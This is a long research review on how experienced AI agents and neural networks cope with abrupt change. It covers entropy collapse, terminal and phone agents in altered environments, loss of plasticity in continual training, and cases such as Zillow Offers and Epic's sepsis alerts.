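Researchers disagree about how much entropy collapse matters. Some developers try to prevent it, while other studies have improved performance by lowering entropy on purpose. Chen and colleagues found that lower entropy was not enough by itself to improve results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy is a poor guide to performance on most benchmarks, and that models with a more severe collapse are worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy less well.

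Agents that act over many steps don't always follow the same pattern. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language models on simulated household tasks and on shopping from an online catalogue. Entropy fell at first, as the models learned to write valid commands. Then it repeatedly shot up and subsided.

The proposed explanation is that the network represents successful and failed attempts similarly, so an update that discourages a failure also discourages similar successes. The model's choices then become more varied until its attempts differ enough for training to reinforce the successful ones again. As the model settles on those, its attempts become more alike, and the cycle repeats.

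The extra variety was not very useful. When entropy rose, the models repeated sentences and chose product attributes that did not appear on the page. Practitioners run into both too little entropy and too much. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 of training, and devotes another chapter to entropy explosions in later versions.

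These findings concern tasks whose rules stay the same, so they don't show what a model would do if a method that had always worked suddenly failed. A plateau in mathematics performance after an entropy collapse shows only that more of the same training has stopped helping.

### Breaking an assumption behind a success

Singh and colleagues tested this with agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. They started from successful runs and looked for a condition each run depended on. For example, an agent might save its results in a folder called /workspace, assuming it could write there. The researchers then made the folder read-only. The agent could still finish the task by restoring its write permission.

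GPT-5.5 analysed the successful runs, proposed changes and built the new environments. A change could affect what the agent observed, which commands it could use, what it had permission to do, or how the computer responded. The researchers kept a changed task only if the original solution failed, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it in at least one attempt. This produced 345 pairs of tasks from three collections. Seven models each attempted every task five times.

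Success rates fell by an average of 30.7 percentage points on the first collection, Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. Some decline was certain, because the researchers had discarded any change that didn't break the original solution. The averages therefore don't show how often agents would fail after an ordinary software update, and the differences between models are more informative.

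The table shows the results on Endless Terminals. The last column is the success rate in the changed environment divided by the rate in the original one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio, capped at 1, to measure robustness to changes in the environment.

| Model | Success, original | Success, changed | Gap in percentage points | Share of success kept |
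|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |

Some rankings reversed after the changes. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks, but about 12 points worse than either after the changes. GPT-OSS-120B likewise started ahead of Grok-4.20 and then fell behind it. These reversals give some support to the prediction that success before a change does not predict success after it.

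But the support is limited. The four best models on the original Endless Terminals tasks were also the four best on the changed ones, and on TB-Lite all seven models kept the same order. An agent's record before a change is a fairly good guide to its rank afterwards, but a poor guide to how much its performance will drop.

These agents had no memory of doing the original task, so this differs from the calendar experiment. They relied on expectations from training about how computers normally behave. Those expectations are usually correct, and an agent that checked every folder before using it would waste a lot of time.

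### Seeing a problem without finding its cause

Singh and colleagues also gave the agents the same changed tasks with a sentence in the instructions telling them exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. Adding the sentence recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed. The rest remained even when the agents knew, so they also had some difficulty finding or carrying out another approach.

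It would be easy to conclude that the agents overlooked the change, but the records of their runs show otherwise. A judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled how far each run got, from meeting the changed component to revising the strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was different about equally often:

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
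| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20's failures were mostly in diagnosing problems it had already recognised. For example, an agent might see an error when it tries to save a file but never work out that the whole folder is read-only. Telling the agent what has changed gives it the diagnosis as well as the warning, which may be why it helped so much.

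The weaker models more often retried an approach that had failed, and they gave up sooner. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals, while the three weakest models added less than one. The judge's labels may contain errors, and a closely related model judged GPT-5.5's runs. The pattern still fits the prediction that agents often notice a change without revising their approach, at least for the weaker models.

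More reasoning helped some agents. When GPT-5.4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and the gap shrank from 44.0 points to 32.6. Its weights were the same, so at low effort the model was failing tasks it could solve. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

### What training on success actually changed

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of training by comparing the same model before and after. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on 8,000 terminal tasks in ordinary environments, then tested it on separate tasks in their original and changed forms.

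After GRPO training, the model's success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% in the original environments and from 7.1% to 11.1% in changed ones. The gap between the two therefore grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points. This wider gap is not enough to show that practice makes an agent brittle, because the model also improved in the changed environments.

Both before and after training, the model's success rate on changed tasks was 20% of its rate on unchanged tasks. Both rates grew by a factor of almost 1.6, as we would expect if the model had become better at terminal tasks in general but no better or worse at adapting. If training had destroyed its ability to adapt, its success rate on changed tasks should have fallen, or at least grown by a much smaller factor.

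The result is somewhat uncertain because the rise from 7.1% to 11.1% on 140 pairs of tasks amounts to fewer than six additional tasks. The model may also have stopped solving some changed tasks that it could solve before, while starting to solve others. But the figures don't support the claim that GRPO made the model worse at coping with change.

Singh and colleagues then tried training that included changed environments. In one version, the model practised 8,000 different tasks, half of them with a changed environment. In another, it practised 4,000 tasks, each with and without the change.

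| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Success, original | Success, changed | Gap in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary environments | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, another training method, ordinary environments | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, every task in both forms | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
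| The same, with each action labelled by purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Training on changed environments more than doubled success after a change and barely reduced success in ordinary environments. The gap in success between ordinary and changed environments ended up about as large as before any training, although the model was now roughly four times as successful on changed tasks. The gap alone is therefore a poor measure of brittleness.

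The ECHO result also counts against blaming success itself. ECHO used no changed environments, yet the model kept almost twice the share of its performance that it kept after GRPO. The way a model learns from ordinary tasks evidently affects how well it adapts.

In the last row, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction only after training raised success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with it from the start raised success to 37.9%.

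Rewarding particular kinds of action added little. The best of three such schemes reached a success rate of 38.8%, and one that rewarded exploration after a diagnosis reduced it to 25.1%.

It isn't clear how far the lessons carry over. The test tasks were new to the model, but the same procedure produced the changes in both training and testing. On TB-Lite, the gains were much smaller, from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% when the model had practised each task in both forms. Each run also started from the same original model, so the experiment doesn't test whether long training makes a network less able to learn from further training.

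### Interruptions on a phone

A study of agents that operate Android phones found somewhat less favourable results for ordinary training. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 236 tasks and introduced ten kinds of problem while the agents were working, such as a pop-up covering the screen, a tap landing in the wrong place or the phone not responding. Most of these are interruptions rather than regime changes, because the original approach usually works again once the agent has dealt with them.

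All 16 models did worse with these anomalies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best on undisturbed tasks, fell from 74.2% to an average of 66.5%. People's scores on the same tasks barely fell, from 94.1% to 93.4%.

Gan and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO on undisturbed tasks. GUI-Owl-7B's success rate on those tasks rose from 63.1% to 69.9%, but its average success rate with anomalies rose only from 47.7% to 48.9%. Its success rate with anomalies was 76% of its undisturbed rate before training and 70% afterwards. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, this ratio fell from 73% to 64%.

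In this study, the models improved mostly on tasks that went smoothly. On average, they did not become worse at handling problems, though GUI-Owl-7B's score fell by 1.7 points on one kind of problem, in which the phone carried out a different action from the one the agent had planned.

Training on a particular kind of disruption helped when the disruption was brief. Training with pop-ups and similar interruptions raised GUI-Owl-7B's success with them from 43.2% to 54.2%, but training with loops of repeated screens raised its success with loops only from 35.6% to 36.4%. Gan and colleagues suggest that the agents rely too much on the current screen and too little on what has happened over several steps, which would make it hard for them to detect that they keep returning to the same place.

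### Why skill at unfamiliar games doesn't settle the question

Models became much better at navigating unfamiliar environments during 2026. The main evidence comes from the benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the goal and the controls by trying things.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup |
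|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the March score was the best at the benchmark's launch. A Portuguese-language article by TecStudio (2026) reports the first perfect score. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November figures for both setups from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark.

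In the standard setup, the model decides which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The large difference between the two setups in September is another example of experience helping while it is still valid.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* finds that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the typical person who was also new to the games, so it did not win by trying everything. Chen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with the recent emergence of reasoning models. If such training generally left models unable to explore, it would be hard to explain why scores rose from below 1% to above 60% in six months.

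But these games test novices. The player has never seen the game before, so it has no past success with a method that no longer works. The calendar agents usually did well as novices too, so a high score on these games doesn't rule out the failures that came with experience. A low score also doesn't mean that an agent will adapt badly to change, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the games but kept 77% of its success when terminal tasks changed.

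One game does show how an early success can mislead. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions. Its theory that clicking teleported its character was wrong but happened to be good enough for that level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. The model kept its theory, clicked on each target to fill it, and never recovered. Levitt and March would call this superstitious learning.

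Even here, we can't tell whether the first win caused the later failure, because Opus 4.7 did badly on almost all of the benchmark. A proper test would let an agent win several levels, reverse one of the rules without notice, and compare its progress with that of a fresh copy that starts after the reversal.

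## Can a network trained for a long time still learn something new?

A developer whose agent fails after an abrupt change can retrain it under the new conditions. This works only if the network has not lost its plasticity, or ability to learn new things, during long training. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) points out that ordinary evaluations don't measure plasticity.

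### Forgetting is a different problem

Suppose the invoice office finally switches to system B, and the staff practise on it for six months. If the office was only in a competency trap, they will process far more invoices than they ever did on A, because all they lacked was practice. If the staff had lost plasticity, they might still process 65 a day, while new recruits reached 120 in the same six months.

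With catastrophic forgetting, the staff would reach 120 on B but no longer know how to use A. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes such forgetting as a persistent problem for language models fine-tuned on one task after another, since performance on earlier tasks can drop sharply. After a regime change, forgetting an outdated method does no harm by itself, but an agent retrained on a new calendar service might also get worse at writing emails.

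### Two thousand tasks and a walking robot

The best-known demonstration of plasticity loss comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. Each task required a network to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. They trained the network for 250 passes through 1,200 images, tested it on 200 others, and moved on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have done as well on the last as on the first.

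An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. An accuracy of 77% is about the level of a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels. Accuracy declined at every step size tested, so the constant step size that lets a bandit learner recover quickly does not prevent the loss here.

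In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. Earlier training helped up to about 40 kinds of object, but by 100, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the one trained from scratch.

Their third experiment resembles a regime change. A simulated ant-like robot with eight joints earned rewards mainly for moving forwards. After every 2 million time steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changed abruptly, so the same movements had different results although the goal stayed the same. The robot, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO, walked well until the first change, then did worse and worse with further changes. When the researchers added a penalty on large weights and a method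 called continual backpropagation, performance dropped at each change and then recovered.

Even when friction stayed constant, ordinary PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing every episode. Researchers usually stop such experiments at around 3 million steps, so they would not see the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute it to the network forgetting a good way of walking and then being unable to learn one again.

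### What changes inside the network

A network on its first task differs from the same network on its 2,000th only in its weights. The weights start as small random numbers, and something about those numbers evidently makes learning easy. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany the loss of this ability to learn.

Some units stop responding. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The most common type in these experiments outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the network's error. If a unit's sum is negative for every example, a tiny change has no effect, so training doesn't change its weights and the unit keeps outputting zero. In a series of 800 tasks with scrambled images of handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units stopped responding in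 this way.

The weights also grow, which can make the error much more sensitive to some adjustments than to others. Suppose the error has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size above 0.02, the network would overshoot further with each step in the sharp direction. At 0.01, each step closes only 1% of the remaining distance in the shallow direction, so the network needs 69 steps to get halfway. If the curvatures were 10 and 1, it could use a step size of 0.1 and get halfway in seven steps.

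Finally, the network's internal representations use fewer dimensions. Researchers measure this by the effective rank of a layer:

effective rank = e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is dimension k's share of the layer's total activity, measured by singular values, and H is the same entropy formula used to measure variety in a model's choices. If four dimensions contribute equally, the effective rank is 4. If one contributes 97% and the other three 1% each, it is about 1.2. A few dimensions may be enough for the task the network has just learned but are a poor starting point for learning the next one.

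These changes only partly explain plasticity loss. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, made it worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures.

### Replacing units that do little

Continual backpropagation adds one step to ordinary training. For each unit, it keeps a running score of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

score ← 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

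At long intervals, the method replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit gets random incoming weights, like those of a new network, and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it does not affect the network's answers. It would therefore score zero and be replaced next, so the method protects it for a set number of updates. In one experiment, the method replaced one unit in a layer of 512 roughly every 200 updates.

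With this method, the network kept its ability to learn through 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Its earlier training also sped up its learning: on the last task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, while a network starting from scratch needed about 125. The random replacements restore variety, much as new recruits did in March's simulation.

Penalising large weights also helped, but in the robot experiments the penalty alone had to be so strong that it kept the robot from finding better ways to walk. A weaker penalty was enough when combined with continual backpropagation.

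### Eight languages, then Vietnamese

These networks were small compared with language models, and many of their tasks were artificial. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on ordinary text instead. Each model read 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with new English text. Some models went through as many as 48 of these cycles.

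After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its prediction error fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. Before each language, they also reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that stores recent adjustments, so any loss of plasticity came from the model's weights.

All eight models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest worsened after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million parameters worsened only after the seventh. Larger models got better at learning Vietnamese at first, presumably because what they had learned from other languages helped.

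To estimate when the decline began, the researchers tested the models more often and smoothed the results. They then fitted a scaling law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of languages, counting repeats, that the model has been trained on when the decline begins. P is the model's number of parameters, excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers. The last column shows the law's prediction for each model.

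| Parameters | Measured start of the decline | Start according to the law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

A model ten times as large can train about 6.7 times as long before its ability to learn new things starts to decline, so greater size delays the problem but doesn't prevent it. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) had found the same on simple image tasks, where even networks too large for a single graphics processor lost some of this ability.

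The effect is small, however. Before the decline began, the total prediction error while learning Vietnamese had fallen by about 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% for the largest. For the smallest model, the choice of language just before the test could change the result by 1.7%, often hiding the loss of plasticity. To reduce this noise, the researchers ran their extra tests only after Chinese, German and Russian, which had similar effects on learning Vietnamese.

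Earlier training can still help a network after its ability to learn starts to decline. The 27-million-parameter model's ability to learn began to decline after about 80 billion tokens, but until 320 billion it still learned Vietnamese faster than it had after its first cycle.

The suspected causes also don't explain when the decline begins. Average weight size fell for 12 cycles in the 106-million-parameter model while learning got worse, and it rose in the 53-million-parameter model while learning improved. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units had become nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model had the most severe loss of plasticity, even though its inactive units did not keep increasing.

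### A long stable period followed by one change

Most of these experiments involve many changes, but the usual worry about experienced agents is that a long period of success will leave them unable to cope with a single change. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues came closer to testing this when they trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages. All three still eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, so plasticity loss does not require abrupt changes during training.

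Abrupt changes do seem to make the loss of learning ability worse. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first result after 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated, and after 475 billion when the mixture was constant. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found a much larger difference in a small network that had to memorise random labels for images. When the labels changed abruptly, its accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 changes. When each set of labels blended into the next in small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for most of the experiment. Random labels give a network nothing useful to carry over, so this is a harsher test than learning another language.

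*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence from a larger model with a long, stable history. It compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained version scored up to 3% worse on following instructions and about 2% worse on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. The paper did not find this effect in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

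Much of the damage was forgetting. Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and found that it did more harm the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning had the same effect, because it also changes the weights. Smaller adjustments protect what the model already knows but can also keep it from learning the new task well. When the researchers taught OLMo-1B to interpret images, longer training kept improving its performance on images, but the model lost more of its other abilities.

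Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their law fits these results. It predicts that the decline starts at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. But this is weak confirmation, because the two studies measured different things and the 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times the size of any that Hernandez-Garcia's team trained.

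### Too much practice before reinforcement learning

Developers often train a language model to imitate good examples before they use reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for either two or 32 passes through a set of mathematics examples. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 15.2% on a mathematics test after two passes and 15.8% after 32, so a developer would have had a slight reason to choose the version trained for longer. But the version trained for longer gained much less from reinforcement learning.

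The network had already gone through something like entropy collapse, with an entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.184 after two passes. Some of its difficulty may therefore have come from trying too few approaches, rather than from being unable to change. Averaging its weights with those of the original model and resetting the units most responsible for its overconfidence made reinforcement learning effective again.

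Developers can also prepare a model for later training during pretraining, the first and longest stage. They usually shrink all the weights slightly at each step, a technique called weight decay, with a standard setting of 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models with up to 4 billion parameters learned new tasks better after pretraining with stronger weight decay. A one-billion-parameter model with a long pretraining predicted text best with a setting of 0.1, but did best after fine-tuning with 0.3. The model that predicts text best after pretraining may therefore learn less well later. The models in the Vietnamese experiment used 0.1, so a higher setting might have delayed their decline.

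### Why starting again can fail

Resetting every weight to a random value restores plasticity completely, but it also erases everything the network knows. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, propose a partial reset that changes the weights as little as possible while giving them a property of good starting weights. If W is the table of weights in a layer, their method looks for a new table W̃ that satisfies

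minimise ‖W − W̃‖², subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

The first part adds up the squared changes to the weights. Under the condition, the layer no longer amplifies some patterns in its input more than others. For example, a layer might triple the strength of one pattern and reduce another to a tenth of its strength. After the reset, it passes on both at their original strength. The exact solution is W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), and a quick approximation adds less than 1% to training time. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that moving towards this condition limits the curvature of the error, evens out activity among units and keeps the effective rank high.

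A test of FIRE used a language model with about 100 million parameters, trained first on Wikipedia articles and then on a mixture of those articles and other web text. Without a reset, the longer the model trained in the first stage, the worse it did in the second. FIRE largely prevented this decline. A full reset did worse than no reset at all, because the restored plasticity did not make up for the lost knowledge.

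In the ImageNet series, by contrast, completely resetting the network before each task would have given almost the same final accuracy as continual backpropagation, but it would have taken many more passes through the images. The reset loses little because telling stop signs from school buses requires little knowledge of cats and houses. Resetting a language model trained on Wikipedia would erase most of the grammar it needs for other English text.

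FIRE still needs testing on larger language models. In the experiments, the old training data remained available, so a network could relearn some of what the reset had disturbed. A developer with only recent records of an agent's work would not have this safeguard.

### When an agent would meet this problem

An agent with fixed weights cannot lose plasticity while it works, so the problem matters only when a developer trains the weights again. Even then, the developer can return to an earlier saved version or start with a new network, although training a new large language model may cost millions of dollars.

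A few rounds of retraining are unlikely to make a network much worse at learning. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on mathematics, programming and general questions in turn, and found the later tasks only mildly harder to learn. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model kept learning new tasks well through reinforcement learning, with little forgetting. The training left the model's original weights fixed and changed only about 100 million added ones, which may have protected it. Dohare and colleagues also expect little loss when a network learns only a few tasks, and note that earlier training usually helps at first.

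The largest model in the Vietnamese experiment had 314 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind most current agents. If the experiment's scaling law held for larger models, some of them would already be past the start of the decline. For instance, the law predicts that a model with 8 billion parameters would start to decline after about 10 trillion tokens, and Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion. But a model at the start of the decline would have only just stopped getting better at learning, and might still learn much faster than a new one.

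The risk would be greater for an agent that updated its weights after each day's work. It would go through 365 rounds of training in a year, and the largest model began to decline after only 118 languages. However, each round would probably involve far less text than the 5 billion tokens in that experiment, and it isn't clear whether the number of rounds or the total amount of training matters more.

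## What happened when deployed automated systems met abrupt change?

Companies and hospitals have run automated systems through abrupt changes, but unlike the tests of experienced agents, these deployments had no novice copy of the system for comparison. This makes their losses hard to interpret. Almost any system fitted to old conditions does worse in new ones, which is ordinary distribution shift. Experience does harm only if the same system would have done better with a shorter or less successful record. Three well-documented cases, all involving older kinds of software than language-model agents, show little sign of harm from experience.

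### Zillow's home purchases in 2021

Zillow, an American property website, ran a programme called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes. Zillow had to predict what each home would sell for some months later, after house prices had risen steeply. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought but had presumably already signed contracts to buy.

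Managers noticed within months and intervened. In October, they stopped signing new contracts and blamed a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). On 2 November, they closed the programme and announced that they would lay off about a quarter of the company's staff. The chief executive, Rich Barton, now said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

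The write-down was large more because of the number of homes Zillow bought than because of the average error. It came to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, or roughly 8% of the average price of the homes Zillow sold. If Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold, the same average error would have cost about $95 million. Zillow bought three homes for every one it sold, partly by choice and partly because the backlog delayed sales. It therefore committed itself to thousands of purchases before it had seen the results of earlier ones, whereas a bandit learner sees each outcome before it chooses again.

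The programme had never had a long run of success that could explain its failure. The division that included it lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020 and another $118 million in the first half of 2021. The loss had shrunk from 18% to 8% of revenue, which may have encouraged managers to expand, but the accounts don't show whether it did. They also don't separate the effect of the software's forecasts from that of any decision by managers to bid higher, so we can't tell how much of the $304 million was due to the model.

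### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some hedge funds that choose shares by statistical rules suffered unprecedented losses. These funds buy the shares their rules rate highly and bet against the ones rated poorly. Khandani and Lo's *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* quotes the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, the chance of even one such loss would be less than one in 10¹³⁷, so estimates of risk based on the past were evidently badly wrong.

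To find out what had happened, Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios based on five common ways of valuing shares. They also simulated a market-making strategy, which earns small profits by trading quickly with people who want to buy or sell. In the published version of their paper, they conclude that funds had been selling shares since July to reduce their debts, and that from 8 August traders who normally take the other side of such sales temporarily withdrew their money. One burst of selling on 1 August lasted 45 minutes. A longer one on 6 August lasted from the market's opening until 1 pm.

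Debt can turn a modest loss into a large sale. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and holds $700 million of shares. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund loses $35 million and has $65 million left. To get back to its original ratio of seven to one, it has to sell $210 million of shares. Those sales lower the price, and some other funds that hold the same shares then have to sell too.

Khandani and Lo found that the simulated market-making strategy lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after. The method therefore still worked, and the shock was not a lasting regime change. A learner that abandoned the strategy after a few terrible days would have missed the recovery, so slow adaptation was an advantage here.

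People noticed immediately because the losses appeared in each day's prices, and the funds' managers intervened by selling, which was a large part of the problem. Experience may have contributed indirectly, because funds that study the same market history with similar methods tend to end up holding similar shares, much like companies that use copies of one agent. But each fund's owners chose how much it borrowed. Khandani and Lo had only indirect evidence of what the funds held, so nobody can tell how much of the losses came from the models and how much from the debt.

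### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The version in use in early 2020 was trained on data from patients treated before the pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared its alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

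Part of that increase arose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were missing. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day. Some or all of those may have been correct, because more than a quarter of the people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the loss they document is extra work for staff. They add that even a correct alert might have led to the wrong response, since hospitals had designed their procedures for bacterial sepsis.

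Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

The Epic sepsis model had no long record of success that could have created a competency trap. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined the same version in two emergency departments in 2023, well after the first wave. The model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and half of its alerts came no earlier than the sepsis. A 2026 test of the second version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 227,091 hospital stays and still found many false alarms, with accuracy that varied widely between hospitals. It also notes that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients, which is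 a decision by the owner rather than a failure of the model.

Slower change harms these models too. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did for patients from 2008 to 2010. This is ordinary distribution shift. The training data were old, and there is no reason to think that using less of them would have helped.

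Software can look for such shifts before nurses complain. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a monitor that compares recent patients with earlier ones over a moving 14-day window. It detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests, but found none when two others upgraded a heart test. Such a monitor can detect that the patients have changed, but someone still has to check whether the model's predictions have become worse.

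### Trading agents in rising and falling markets

Language-model agents now trade shares for users, and markets change direction often enough to test them. Wang (*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, 2026) tested six small and mid-sized models on three past markets. Every fifth trading day, an agent saw prices, news and its current holdings, and could buy or sell any of 56 large American stocks. The table covers the runs in which Wang hid company names and dates. The trend-following rule uses moving averages of past prices and makes no forecast.

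| Market | Index fund | Average return of each model, lowest to highest | Trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |
| 2022, long decline | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| January to November 2026, rise | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |

The agents had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February 2020, but 14% when it reached its lowest point in late March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to 42%. They responded to the crash, but sold and bought back too late. The agents had access to their return so far and the gain or loss on each holding, but they had started trading only weeks before the crash, so a long history of success can't explain these delays.

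The agents lost less than the index fund in 2022 mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. Similar caution may explain some favourable results elsewhere. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat a buy-and-hold return of 0.4% over four months, and all had smaller falls along the way. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents often beat buy-and-hold in live markets, though results varied a lot between agents and assets.

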